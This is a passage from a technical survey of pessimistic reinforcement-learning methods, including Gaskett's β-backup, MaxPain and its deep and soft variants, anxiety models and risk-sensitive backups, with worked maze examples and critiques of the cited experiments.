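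The κ methods did best over the first 100 episodes, most clearly under attack. Over 100,000 episodes they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. The attack setting favours them because its failures match their target's assumptions in both kind and frequency. They also did well with random failures, which is better evidence because their target assumes that a failure produces the worst action, and a random action is only sometimes the worst. They could also gain in the setting without failures, because the agent kept exploring and so still made mistakes.

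In a further experiment, each method trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then faced 50,000 test episodes with them, at rates from 0.1 to 20 per cent per state. Klima and colleagues set ϰ to the true rate each time and averaged the results over 10 trials. In Puddle World, the κ methods clearly beat the others, and Q(κ) was best at every rate. In the cliff task, the κ methods were often no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA.

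Klima and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the layout of the cliff task, which has few routes that are both safe and short. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Only three rows lie above the cliff, and each row further up adds two moves. The edge route is best up to an attack rate of about 0.2 per cent, the middle row from there to about 4 per cent, and the top row above that. But SARSA and Expected SARSA explore 10 per cent of the time, which already gives them reason to use the middle row. The cautious methods should therefore all take the same route over much of the tested range, so the task cannot be used to distinguish them there.

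The last test measured how the κ methods perform when ϰ is wrong. They were trained with ϰ = 0.1 and then tested at attack rates between 2.5 and 20 per cent. In Puddle World they still beat all the other methods. On the cliff they performed about as well as SARSA, whose own results varied widely between trials. So an error in ϰ of a factor of two to four seems not to matter much. A designer's uncertainty may be much larger, though, since they may not know whether a component fails once in a hundred steps or once in a hundred thousand.

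### A model of anxiety

Zorowitz and colleagues use Gaskett's backup to describe people. They write it with a parameter w = 1 − β, so an agent with w = 1 is optimistic and one with w = 0 is fully pessimistic. The values below are converted to β. All their results are simulations, which they compare with the general pattern of earlier experiments. They do not fit β to any individual's choices.

Zorowitz and colleagues found that in their open grid, negative values already spread from the harmful square at β = 0.5, though less far than under min. They match this spread, and the detours it causes, to three symptoms of anxiety disorders: exaggerated threat, fear of situations only distantly connected with the danger, and avoidance that starts long before it is needed.

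Their second simulation models a laboratory game in which players pump up a virtual balloon. Each pump earns money but may burst the balloon, in which case the player loses everything earned so far. Players can cash out at any time, and more anxious people tend to do so earlier. The more pessimistic simulated agents, with β = 0.4 and β = 0.8, also cash out earlier.

A simplified balloon task shows how this happens. In this version, each of the first eight pumps safely earns 1, and the ninth always bursts the balloon. An optimistic agent pumps eight times and stops. An agent with β = 0.4 works backwards from that point. With 8 in hand, the best action is to stop, which adds 0, and the worst is to pump, which loses 8, so the future value of having 8 in hand is 0.4 × (−8) = −3.2. The eighth pump is therefore worth 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, and the agent prefers to stop at 7. With β = 0.8, the same calculation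 makes it stop at 4. Every outcome is certain, and the agent would never actually make the ninth pump. It stops early only because its value estimates give weight to the worst action, as if it might take it.

In another task, people plan three moves through a network in which a large loss sometimes leads to an even larger gain. They tend to avoid the large loss even when the whole path is worth taking. An earlier explanation is that people stop thinking about a path once they meet a big loss on it. In the pessimistic model, they consider the whole path but expect to miss the gain at the end. Zorowitz and colleagues propose distinguishing the two explanations by changing only what comes after the loss. If people stop thinking at the loss, the change should make no difference, but in the pessimistic model, more people should take the path when what follows the loss is better.

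The model may also explain why anxiety can outlast its cause. Once negative values have spread far from a danger, correcting the belief behind them does not correct the values, and relearning them takes many steps. Zorowitz and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for relapse after treatment. The example maze shows a second obstacle, which they also describe in patients. Avoidance preserves the fear by preventing the experience that would remove it. Suppose an agent has learned with β = 0.7, and someone then resets β to 0. The agent's stored values are still −0.36 for the Ledge, −0.08 for Path 1 and 0 for the Refuge, so it keeps choosing the Refuge and never updates the other two. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single visit to the Ledge would raise its value to 0.27, and the agent would choose the Ledge from then on.

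Zorowitz and colleagues' most distinctive prediction is that anxious people will show a weaker or reversed preference for free choice, which they left to later experiments to test. People usually prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that does not, even when the payoffs are the same. The max explains this preference if value estimates are noisy, because the higher of two noisy estimates is on average above either one alone. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners at each of three levels of pessimism, with 100 trials each and random payoffs of +1 or −1, and the preference weakened as pessimism increased. Ignoring the effects of learning, the bonus for a choice between two options is proportional to 1 − 2β, so it should disappear at β = 0.5 and become a dislike of choice above that.

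### Expecting mistakes that never come

The anxious agent expects to take the worst action later, but it always chooses greedily, so this expectation is always false, as Zorowitz and colleagues intend. In Klima and colleagues' model, however, the same expectation can be true.

If an adversary takes over with probability β, the formula gives the exact value of the next state to an agent that chooses greedily whenever it is in control. Choosing greedily is then the best available policy, and the formula assumes the behaviour that actually occurs. To show how believing in the adversary affects reward in the example maze, the table gives the expected discounted reward from Start for an agent that makes the first move itself and may lose control to an adversary at each later move.

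| Route taken when in control | Control never fails | Fails 10% of the time | Fails 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.36 |
| Paths | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| Refuge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each column the best route is the one an agent with the correct β would choose. An agent with β = 0.1 whose control never fails loses 0.09 by taking the paths, a moderate loss in exchange for a safety margin. With β = 0.7, the same agent gives up everything it could have earned. Setting β too low does less harm here. An agent with β = 0 whose control fails 10 per cent of the time loses only 0.05, though it would lose far more with a deeper Pit.

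An agent could discover that its belief is false by keeping a record of its own choices. If control failed 10 per cent of the time, the chance of 44 moves in a row without a failure would be below 1 per cent, so even a short record without failures is strong evidence against β = 0.1. The backup contains no such record, so β stays at the value the designer chose. A record would help much less with rare failures, because ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 4,600 moves without a failure, and by then the disaster may have happened. A fixed β makes most sense when control can fail, failures are too rare to learn from, and a single failure would be very harmful.

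Even where control does fail, β is the probability of taking the worst action, not of making any mistake. A robot with four possible moves that moves at random 10 per cent of the time takes the worst move only 2.5 per cent of the time. At the edge of a cliff, setting β to 0.1 would overstate its danger fourfold. Mixing the mean into the backup, instead of the min, describes this robot's failures better. The min suits failures that specifically produce the worst action, such as those caused by a deliberate attack, and is also reasonable when nobody knows what form a failure will take.

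Zorowitz and colleagues make a similar distinction for people. Someone may doubt their own future choices, believe that the world will not respond to good choices, or be unsure what situation they are in. All three can produce much the same avoidance, but they would call for different therapy. The researchers add that pessimism can be adaptive where a catastrophic loss is possible, so the disorder may lie in how pessimistic someone is.

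### Who sets the degree of pessimism

Mahajan and Seymour identify a limitation of worst-case methods that also applies to β, which is that someone must decide how pessimistic to be. An engineer with good fault statistics can use them as a starting point for choosing β. Without them, the choice may still not need to be precise, since every β from 0.07 to 0.65 leads to the same route in the maze. But the width of that range depends on the rewards and the layout, and the designer does not know either threshold in advance.

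*Balanced Q-learning* (Karimpanal, Le and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent adjust the weight, arguing that a fixed one requires knowing the right value for each environment beforehand. The weight, β, applies to the best action, whereas Gaskett's applies to the worst, and it starts at 1. After each update, the agent checks its prediction error, which is the target minus the old estimate. The next target leans towards the max if the estimate was too low and towards the min if it was too high. A running average of these adjusted weights becomes the agent's general level of optimism.

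In the cliff task, with 10 per cent exploration, Karimpanal and colleagues' agent kept away from the cells next to the edge, while standard Q-learning walked along the edge. A neural network version also had the highest average score on all five small Atari-style games they tried, scoring 85 on Space Invaders against 37 for DQN. However, those games do not measure safety, and the gains may come from reducing overestimated values, which is part of what the method is meant to do.

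The rule tracks surprise rather than loss of control. Every reward on the cliff is negative, so value estimates that start at zero have to fall, and each downward correction makes the agent more pessimistic. If the estimates started far too low, they would have to rise, and the weight would stay at or near full optimism. The agent's caution could therefore depend on its starting values as well as on the danger. The designer no longer has to choose the degree of pessimism but still influences it, less visibly, by setting those values.

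For people, β would have to be inferred from behaviour, and several kinds of caution look alike. Mahajan and Seymour list as an open question whether tasks can separate pessimism about one's own future control from a heightened concern with the worst share of chance outcomes. In *Learning Dynamics in Anxiety*, Muñiz Jiménez, Mijangos and Bouzas (2025) simulate cliff walking by agents with imperfect control over their actions. One of their models learns from rewards and punishments at different speeds, the other gives them different weights, and neither uses the β-pessimistic backup. The weight on punishment affected planning more than the speed of learning did, and they link a high weight to avoidance, overestimated threat and generalised fear. Zorowitz and colleagues derive largely the same symptoms from distrust of one's own later choices, so avoidance alone does not show whether a person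 weights punishment heavily or distrusts their later choices.

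## Learning reward and punishment separately

In a single table of Q-values, rewards and punishments weaken each other as they spread back to earlier states. Under the β-pessimistic backup, a higher β spreads punishments further back but makes rewards fade sooner. An agent can prevent this by keeping two tables, one that contains only rewards and uses the max backup, and another that contains only punishments and uses the min backup. It combines them when it chooses an action. Each signal then fades only through discounting, and the min backup no longer stops goal rewards from reaching distant states, because it applies only to punishments.

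*Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) proposed this design under the name MaxPain. The idea came partly from neuroscience. *Pain*, Seymour's review of how pain guides learning, cites evidence that the brain learns values for pain and for relief from pain in parallel. Seymour argues that keeping both a best-case and a worst-case estimate preserves information that a single number would lose, and so allows safer behaviour. He presents the worst-case estimate as a possible advantage of parallel learning, and the evidence doesn't show that the brain uses anything like a min backup.

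### The example maze with two tables

In the example maze, the reward table, Q₊, contains +1 for reaching the Goal and 0 for the Pit. The punishment table, Q₋, contains −1 for the Pit and 0 for the Goal. The place values are the ones already worked out for max and min, because the Pit never influenced the max values and the Goal never influenced the min values. The simplest way to combine the tables is a weighted sum,

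w · Q₊(s, a) + (1 − w) · Q₋(s, a)

where w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, the agent at Start compares these numbers:

| Move from Start | Q₊ (max) | Q₋ (min) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Path 1 | 0.81 | −0.729 | 0.04 |
| Refuge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the paths and reaches the Goal. It now responds to the size of both outcomes. With w = 0.5, it leaves the Refuge once the Goal is worth more than 0.9, and it risks the Ledge once the Goal is worth more than 1.9. With the Refuge closed, the agent enters the one-way chute only if w is below about 0.08.

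The weight w needs more careful tuning than β did. The agent takes the paths only when w is between about 0.47 and 0.66, whereas the β-pessimistic agent took them for any β between about 0.063 and 0.65. Because both signals arrive at nearly full strength, a modest change in w can make one outweigh the other.

Splitting the rewards would achieve little without the min. If the punishment table in the example maze used max, every place in it would be worth 0, since the agent can always avoid the Pit. The sum would then favour the Ledge, as ordinary Q-learning does. Wang and Uchibe compare MaxPain with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, an earlier method that also learns separate values for parts of the reward, but without a min backup for punishments.

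The sum of Q₊ and Q₋ is hard to interpret. Q₊ is calculated as if the agent will always make the best choice later, and Q₋ as if it will always make the worst. No policy does both, so the sum isn't the value of any policy. It also lacks the mean backup's guarantee that a greedy agent will do at least as well as its values predict. Experiments are needed to show whether using the sum leads to good behaviour.

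### From MaxPain to Deep MaxPain

MaxPain combines values, as in the table above, by scaling the two predictions and using both to choose an action. Elfwing and Seymour tested the method in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They report that early exploration and learning improved substantially and that behaviour became much safer.

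In 2018, Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe replaced the tables with neural networks and called the method Deep MaxPain, which they developed further in 2021. It combines a reward-seeking policy based on Q₊ with the flipped policy based on Q₋, instead of combining the values themselves. Ananth (2024) reports in *Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that the MaxPain design led agents to settle on a route through a maze sooner and improved obstacle avoidance in robots.

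Combining the policies instead of the tables can miss a good compromise. At Start in the example maze, the goal-seeking policy chooses the Ledge and the flipped policy chooses the Refuge. A mixture that follows each policy half the time earns an average discounted reward of 0.45. It never takes the paths, which would earn 0.81, because Path 1 is only the second choice of both policies. The weighted sum does take the paths, because it accounts for how good each action is in both tables. Softer policies sometimes take their second choice, so mixing them would recover part of the compromise.

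Policies have one practical advantage over values, which is that probabilities don't depend on the units of reward. Multiplying all punishments by 100 greatly changes the weighted sum but doesn't change the greedy choice in each table.

### Soft Deep MaxPain, step by step

In 2024, Wang and Uchibe replaced the hard max and min with mellowmax and mellow-min and called the result soft Deep MaxPain.

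1. **Split the reward.** The positive part is r⁺ = max(r, 0) and the negative part is r⁻ = min(r, 0). A collision with r = −0.5 gives r⁺ = 0 and r⁻ = −0.5.
2. **Update the reward values.** The target is r⁺ + γ₊ · MM_η₊ Q₊(s′, ·), with η₊ positive (mellowmax).
3. **Update the punishment values.** The target is r⁻ + γ₋ · MM_η₋ Q₋(s′, ·), with η₋ negative (mellow-min). The two sets of values can have different discount factors and learning rates.
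4. **Form the goal-seeking policy.** π₊ chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(η₊ Q₊(s, a)), so it favours actions that lead to rewards.
5. **Form the flipped policy.** ¬π₋ chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−η₋ Q₋(s, a)). Without the extra minus sign, the same formula gives π₋, a policy that seeks out pain.
6. **Mix them.** The agent acts according to w · π₊ + (1 − w) · ¬π₋.

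With η₊ = +∞ and η₋ = −∞, the method is Deep MaxPain again.

### Which policy takes control

The designer can fix the mixing weight w or let it change from state to state. In their robot experiments, Wang and Uchibe used a hard rule that gives full control to one policy in each state. The agent seeks the goal (w = 1) if V₊(s) is larger than |V₋(s)|, and avoids pain (w = 0) if |V₋(s)| is larger.

An idealised example shows how this rule could behave with the rewards and discount factors from those experiments: +5 for the goal, −0.5 for a collision, γ₊ = 0.99 and γ₋ = 0.9. Suppose the values come from exact max and min backups, and a robot beside a wall can keep colliding with it forever. Its punishment value there is −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5, and each step away from the wall multiplies this by 0.9. Its reward value is 5 one move from the goal, and each additional move away multiplies this by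 0.99.

| Distance from the wall | Size of V₋ | Where the goal-seeking policy has control |
|---|---|---|
| Beside it | 5 | nowhere (a tie one move from the goal) |
| One step away | 4.5 | up to 11 moves from the goal |
| Two steps away | 4.05 | up to 21 moves from the goal |
| Three steps away | 3.65 | up to 32 moves from the goal |

Avoidance therefore outweighs goal-seeking at any position that is one step from a wall and more than 11 moves from the goal. In a maze with narrow corridors, that could be most positions.

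The idealised rule could also make the robot go back and forth forever. For example, a robot two steps from the nearest wall and 20 moves from the goal has a V₊ of 4.13 and a |V₋| of 4.05, so it moves towards the goal. If that move brings it within one step of a wall, V₊ rises to 4.17 but |V₋| rises to 4.5, so the flipped policy takes over and moves it back.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the simulated robots did learn to reach the goal. A robot that avoids walls rarely hits them often enough to bring its punishment values down to −5. Wang and Uchibe also used a learning rate of 0.001 for the punishment values, compared with 0.025 or 0.03 for the reward values. They suggest that the goal-seeking policy dominated by the end of training in the largest maze, so the learned punishment values must have been much closer to zero than the ideal ones along most of the route.

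The worst punishment value and the best reward value both come to 5, probably by design. Wang and Uchibe mention a constraint from the 2021 version of Deep MaxPain that links the discount factors to the rewards, and say that the soft version slightly violates it. Smoothing lowers V₊ and brings V₋ closer to zero, but by different amounts. With five actions and η = ±10, each backup can shrink either value's magnitude by up to 0.16. Over 20 moves with γ₊ = 0.99, this can add up to 2.9, most of the 4.13 that the goal is worth at that distance. The loss in |V₋| can never exceed 1.6, because γ₋ is lower. Mild smoothing of both tables could therefore make the agent more timid.

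In the 2021 version, a fixed temperature determines how much pain counts. Ananth objects that this is biologically unrealistic, because people weigh pain against reward differently depending on what has happened before. Ananth proposes replacing the temperature with a recurrent neural network, which can take past events into account. The proposal is a research plan without results.

### The experience a cautious agent never collects

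The punishment values describe an agent that seeks out pain, but the data come from an agent that avoids it. In principle, Q-learning can learn from such data. In practice, the agent has to try the painful actions often enough, and the better it avoids pain, the less data it collects for learning the punishment values. Wang and Uchibe compare this to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data that someone else collected.

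A deep Q-learning agent stores its recent transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. If both sets of values share one buffer, transitions in which the agent sought rewards or avoided pain soon fill it, and the few informative collisions rarely turn up in a sample. Wang and Uchibe therefore use two buffers. A transition goes into the negative buffer, which trains Q₋, with probability

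D = π₋(a | s) / (π₋(a | s) + π₊(a | s))

and otherwise into the positive buffer, which trains Q₊. D is the probability that the transition came from the pain-seeking policy π₋ and not from the goal-seeking policy π₊, if both were equally likely beforehand. The formula comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a classifier learns to tell two sources of data apart. Here the agent can calculate the ideal classifier without training one. The probability of a transition is the probability of the action times the probability of the next state, and the second factor is the same for both policies, so it cancels.

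With η₊ = 10 and η₋ = −10, a step from the Ledge into the Pit almost certainly enters the negative buffer, and a step from the Ledge to the Goal almost certainly enters the positive one. The move from Start to the Ledge could enter either buffer, because it is on the fastest route to both the Goal and the Pit. Both policies favour it, so D is close to one half.

The formula depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome. If a robot chooses a sensible move and hits a wall by accident, it may therefore store the collision in the positive buffer, where the punishment is useless. But ignoring the outcome also keeps the frequencies of outcomes right within each buffer. If the agent sorted transitions by whether they were punished, the negative buffer would contain every accident but few of the occasions when the same action went well, and Q₋ would overestimate the chance of an accident.

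Two buffers sort the experience the agent already has but don't produce new collisions, so once the agent reliably avoids walls, the negative buffer receives little useful data. In their 2026 paper, Wang and Uchibe contrast reward-punishment learning with constrained safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures and often offers guarantees. A reward-punishment agent must sometimes fail because it learns from its failures. These are harmless in simulation but can damage a real robot.

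The 2026 paper tests the buffers in a grid maze of 36 by 19 cells divided into three rooms. Agents with any replay buffer learned more steadily than agents that updated their values after each transition and then discarded it. Agents with separate buffers also learned faster, took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than agents with a single buffer. Separating the buffers hardly changed the reward values, but the punishment values mapped the dangerous areas more clearly, as expected if the problem was too little painful experience.

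### Three mazes with a simulated robot

The main test of soft Deep MaxPain used a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. Wang and Uchibe built a U-shaped maze, a T-shaped maze and a three-room maze. The robot chose among five directional actions, and a red cylinder marked the goal.

They compared five methods and averaged each over five trials per maze:

- DQN, with one set of values and the max backup
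- soft Q-learning, with one set of values and η = 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 or 0
- Deep MaxPain, with hard max and min
- soft Deep MaxPain with a single buffer
- soft Deep MaxPain with separate buffers

For both soft versions of Deep MaxPain, η₊ took the same five values as in soft Q-learning, and η₋ was always −η₊. Wang and Uchibe measured the number of steps to the goal and the collisions, and showed only the best setting of η for each method and maze:

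| Maze | Soft Q-learning | Soft Deep MaxPain, separate buffers | Soft Deep MaxPain, one buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 0 | ±1,000 | ±1,000 |
| T-maze | 0 | ±100 | ±10 |
| Three rooms | 0 | ±1,000 | ±10 |

Overall, the soft methods took fewer steps and collided less than their hard counterparts. Separate buffers usually did better than a single buffer, but in the three-room maze, the robot with separate buffers collided more than the robot with one buffer, although it reached the goal in fewer steps. The two robots also had very different settings of η, so the buffers may not explain the difference.

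Most surprisingly, the best soft Q-learning agent in all three mazes (first column) used η = 0, which is the mean backup on a single reward signal. It avoided collisions very well in the T-maze and the three-room maze. Wang and Uchibe explain that max favours the shortest path, often regardless of danger, min favours the safest states too strongly, and the mean produces a relatively safe path between the two. An agent with one set of values and no backup parameter to tune was thus competitive with one that had two sets of values, two buffers and a switching rule. In Wang and Uchibe's 2026 paper, the mean agent had consistently fewer collisions than DQN, but it drove cautiously and took longer routes than the two-table methods.

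The experiment provides limited evidence about the operators because it used only five trials, and runs of the same deep reinforcement learning method often differ widely. Selecting the best η also makes the comparison uneven, since the soft methods were tested with five settings and the hard methods with one. Even if all five settings were equally good, the best of their five averages would on average look better than a typical one by about half the standard deviation of a single run. Wang and Uchibe add that the methods' relative performance was sensitive to the hyperparameters.

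The winning settings raise a further doubt. With five actions and η = ±1,000, mellowmax and mellow-min differ from max and min by at most 0.0016 per backup, in a task where the goal is worth 5. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain why the soft version beat the hard one in the U-maze and the three-room maze. The cause could instead be the way the agents chose their actions, or chance. (At η = 0, the formulas for the policies would make every action equally likely, so agents with that setting must have used another rule for acting.)

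DQN and soft Q-learning also used a discount factor of γ = 0.9 throughout, while the reward values in the MaxPain methods used 0.99. For a robot 20 moves from the goal, the ideal reward value under max is 0.68 with γ = 0.9 and 4.13 with γ = 0.99. Some of the two-table methods' advantage in reaching the goal may therefore come from the higher discount factor, which a single set of values could also have used.

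### Policies that influence each other

In soft Deep MaxPain, the two sets of values never affect each other during learning and are combined only when the agent acts. Wang and Uchibe changed this in 2026 with klDMP, in which each policy serves as the starting point for the other.

The change is easiest to see in the KL penalty that mellow-min's imaginary adversary incurs for departing from uniformly random choice. In klDMP, the penalty applies to departures from the goal-seeking policy, so the punishment value of a state becomes

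V₋(s) = (1/η₋) · log Σ π₊(a | s) exp(η₋ Q₋(s, a))

This is mellow-min with each action weighted by how likely the goal-seeking policy is to take it, so a danger counts heavily only if that policy might run into it. With η₋ = −10, the Ledge has a punishment value of −0.93 if π₊ steps into the Pit half the time, −0.54 if it does so once in a hundred times, and −0.12 if it does so once in ten thousand.

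The reward side mirrors this. The goal-seeking policy becomes proportional to ¬π₋(a | s) · exp(η₊ Q₊(s, a)). If ¬π₋ comes from the punishment values alone, the product is proportional to

exp(η₊ Q₊(s, a) + |η₋| Q₋(s, a))

The exponent is a weighted sum of the two values, much as in the original MaxPain, so multiplying the policies restores the compromise between those values that is lost when the policies are mixed. Wang and Uchibe saw this kind of compromise in a grid maze when they held each companion policy fixed. The goal-seeking agent behaved steadily more conservatively as η₊ fell.

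When both policies learn at once, they quickly become almost deterministic, because each is defined in terms of the other and every round of updates multiplies in the same preferences again. The goal-seeking policy then assigns almost no probability to stepping into danger, so the punishment values stop spreading, as also happens under max. This happened in the 9×9 U-maze, where the agent took shortcuts and did not account enough for risk.

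To fix this, Wang and Uchibe mix each companion policy with a uniformly random one, where ε is the random policy's share. At ε = 1 the method reduces to soft Deep MaxPain. Over five runs, shares between 0.3 and 0.6 gave the best balance of short routes and few collisions, and mixing helped most when the policies strongly influenced each other. Some assumed randomness in later actions is therefore needed for the values to reflect danger, which is consistent with the good results of the plain mean.

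Wang and Uchibe then returned to the three robot mazes to test klDMP with η = 1,000 and ε = 0.6. It learned slightly more slowly at first than soft Deep MaxPain, but its routes were about as efficient and its collision rates were more stable. Soft Deep MaxPain reduced collisions quickly early in training, but its collision rate varied more in the three-room maze. The setup gave the new method an advantage because Wang and Uchibe tuned its two parameters for this experiment but used settings from earlier work for the older methods. They also list 10,000 as the 2024 paper's best η for soft Deep MaxPain, but that paper gave 1,000 for two of the mazes and 100 for the third.

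*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) describes another Q-learner, which includes pain in a single reward. It estimates the probability that it is in a hidden state called pain, based on whether its recent experiences were harmful. It then subtracts a multiple of this probability from its reward and learns with ordinary Q-learning. Because the backup is still a max, the pain signal can make painful places less attractive but can't produce the early, wide avoidance that the min backup gives.

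### A separate fear system in people

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, a 2025 study, tests whether people also keep punishment separate, and whether the weight they give it changes with experience. Its model has an ordinary Q-learner with the max backup, which learns from rewards and punishments together, and a fear system that learns only how much pain to expect in each state, V_p(s). The fear system has no min backup, so V_p estimates the pain that follows from the agent's actual behaviour rather than the worst that could happen.

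The fear system also differs from a punishment table in that it doesn't learn which actions avoid pain. It strengthens a preset group of withdrawal actions. Such an action has the strength

(1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s)

and any other action has only the first term. The weight ω can be fixed, or it can follow a running average of the size of the agent's prediction errors. In the flexible version, an agent that is often surprised becomes more fearful, and one that predicts well relies more on its Q-values.

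The researchers simulated both versions in a grid world with a goal worth +1, painful cells worth −0.1 and a 10 per cent chance that a move goes sideways. They averaged the results over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the agent no longer pursued the goal and did badly on both measures, because episodes ended only at the goal and it kept running into pain as it wandered. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω = 0.5 and much faster. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because the random sideways moves kept producing unexpected outcomes.

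A second simulation shows that a fixed level of fear can prevent an agent from learning about a reward that lies behind danger. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm leads to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, behind a painful patch that takes at least 0.5 from the agent. With discounting, the right arm is slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. With more fear, the agent visited the right arm less, and less of its reward spread back through the Q-values. Fear therefore distorted the ordinary values too, because it determined what the agent experienced. Deep MaxPain has the opposite problem, because avoiding punishment leaves it with less data for learning its punishment values.

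The result for the flexible weight needs the same caution as the selection of η, because the researchers tuned the weight's two parameters separately for each environment, using a measure of the balance they wanted to improve. They then compared it with only three fixed weights. They claim only that some settings, not all, ease the trade-off.

In the human test, 28 healthy people wore a virtual-reality headset and saw jellyfish in four colours. In each of 240 trials, they either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back, and a wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock. For two of the colours, the right choice prevented the shock 80 per cent of the time throughout. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the person did in the first half of the experiment, but the right choice helped in the second half. Participants received 89 shocks on average, while guessing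 would have led to about 120.

Simple measures of withdrawal and reaction time showed no statistically significant effect, so the support for a flexible weight comes from comparing models. Of the four models the researchers fitted, the one with a flexible ω predicted choices best, and it also ranked first when they included reaction times. However, the largest improvement came from adding a constant preference for one action, which for most people was touching the jellyfish, and the second largest came from making the weight flexible.

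Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so a weight that declined with practice might fit about as well. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would include colours that become less predictable later. They also don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary, since a single system with a stronger response to punishment might behave similarly. If the flexible weight is real, it suggests that therapists could treat anxiety and chronic pain by helping people tell what they can control from what they can't, so that fear declines when the world becomes predictable, instead of trying to reduce fear everywhere.

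## Caution about choices, about chance and about estimates

A surprise of the kind that raises the fear weight in the jellyfish model can have different causes. The agent may have chosen badly, it may have been unlucky, or its estimate may have been wrong. Researchers have built pessimistic methods for each of these, and the formulas look confusingly alike. They differ in what the minimum ranges over:

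| What the agent doubts | The minimum ranges over | Learning target |
|---|---|---|
| Its own later choices | the actions a′ in the next state | r + γ · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) |
| Chance | the next states s′ that the action can lead to | r + γ · min over s′ of max Q(s′, ·) |
| Its estimates | several estimates Qᵢ of the same action | r + γ · max over a′ of minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′) |

These three kinds of caution are easy to confuse. Gaskett's β-pessimistic rule takes its minimum over actions and averages over chance outcomes exactly as ordinary Q-learning does, yet García and Fernández list it beside an older worst-case method, under the heading of randomness in the environment.

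### A gamble that the min backup accepts

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give a small example of an agent with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in the same state. The risky action gives a reward of 1, but it has a 1 per cent chance of moving the agent to a state where it receives −10 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.9, that bad state is worth −10 / (1 − 0.9) = −100. It has only one action, so every operator gives it the same value.

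Let V be the value of the starting state. Then

- Q(safe) = 0.9 V
- Q(risky) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99 V − 0.01 × 100) = 0.1 + 0.891 V

Each operator computes V from these two numbers differently. The last row shows the backup that Thoppe and colleagues study, which weighs chance outcomes.

| Backup | Q(safe) | Q(risky) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 0.826 | 0.917 | risky |
| mean | 0.43 | 0.53 | risky |
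| min | 0 | 0.1 | risky |
| exponential utility | 0 | −47.59 | safe |

The min agent stays away from an avoidable pit however shallow it is, but it accepts a permanent disaster for a reward of 1. Assuming bad later choices doesn't prevent this disaster, because no later choice causes it. At the starting state, the min backup uses the lower Q-value, which belongs to the safe action.

If anything, min makes the gamble slightly more attractive. The risky action's value is higher by 0.1 − 0.009 V, which is 0.092 under max and 0.1 under min. Min computes V as if the agent will choose the worst actions later, so V is lower and the gamble puts less value at risk.

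Changing the odds doesn't make the operators choose differently either. They all switch to the safe action when the chance of disaster passes 1 in 90, or about 1.1 per cent. At that point the two actions tie and V is 0 under every operator. This includes mellow-min at any η and the β-pessimistic backup at any β, because their values always lie between the min and the max.

The risky choice earns more on average, so a designer who cares only about averages should want it. The average is 0.917, but outcomes vary widely around it, since an agent that gambled at every step and never lost would earn 10. Anyone who would rather give up the 0.917 to avoid that variation needs a backup that takes the spread into account.

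### Backups that weigh chance

All the methods that do this keep the max over actions. They change how the agent combines the values of the possible next states.

The harshest is worst-case Q-learning, which Heger proposed in 1994:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over possible s′ of max Q(s′, ·)

The risky action is then worth 1 − 90 = −89, so the agent chooses the safe one. The update rule, as García and Fernández describe it, needs no learning rate. It replaces the old estimate with the new target only when the target is lower. Estimates can only fall, so they have to start high, and the agent's worst experience affects them permanently, however rare it was. The risky action would end up at −89 even if the disaster struck once in a billion steps, provided the agent had encountered it and learned how bad it is.

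The worst-case rule looks sensible in an example of Heger's that García and Fernández reproduce. One policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the other has 310 for both (each figure also includes a further 2γ). The rule chooses the second, giving up one point on average to avoid a possible loss of more than 250. It does badly where the agent can slip at any step, as in the random cliff world where Gaskett found the method so pessimistic. Every route there has a worst case in which each step goes wrong, so distant goals lose their influence much as they do under min.

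Robust Markov decision processes soften this by limiting how unlucky the agent can be:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over P in 𝒫 of Σ P(s′) max Q(s′, ·)

𝒫 is the set of probability distributions over next states that the designer considers possible for the action. The rule is ordinary Q-learning if 𝒫 contains one distribution, and Heger's rule if it contains every distribution over the possible next states. If the designer believes the chance of disaster could be as high as 2 per cent, the risky action is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent refuses it.

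Exponential utility uses known probabilities but gives bad outcomes more than their share:

Q(s, a) = r − (γ/θ) · log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ max Q(s′, ·))

This formula applies the log-average-exponential of mellow-min to the next states, weighted by their probabilities, instead of to the actions. Thoppe and colleagues set θ to 0.1. The bad state then contributes 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, to the sum, while staying put contributes 0.99. The agent therefore treats the next state as worth −54, although its average value is −1. For small θ, the formula is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. This variance comes from chance, whereas in mellow-min it comes from the agent's own options. The agent refuses the gamble for any θ above about 0.002.

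Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share λ of outcomes. Applied at each step, it gives

Q(s, a) = r + γ · CVaR_λ over s′ of max Q(s′, ·)

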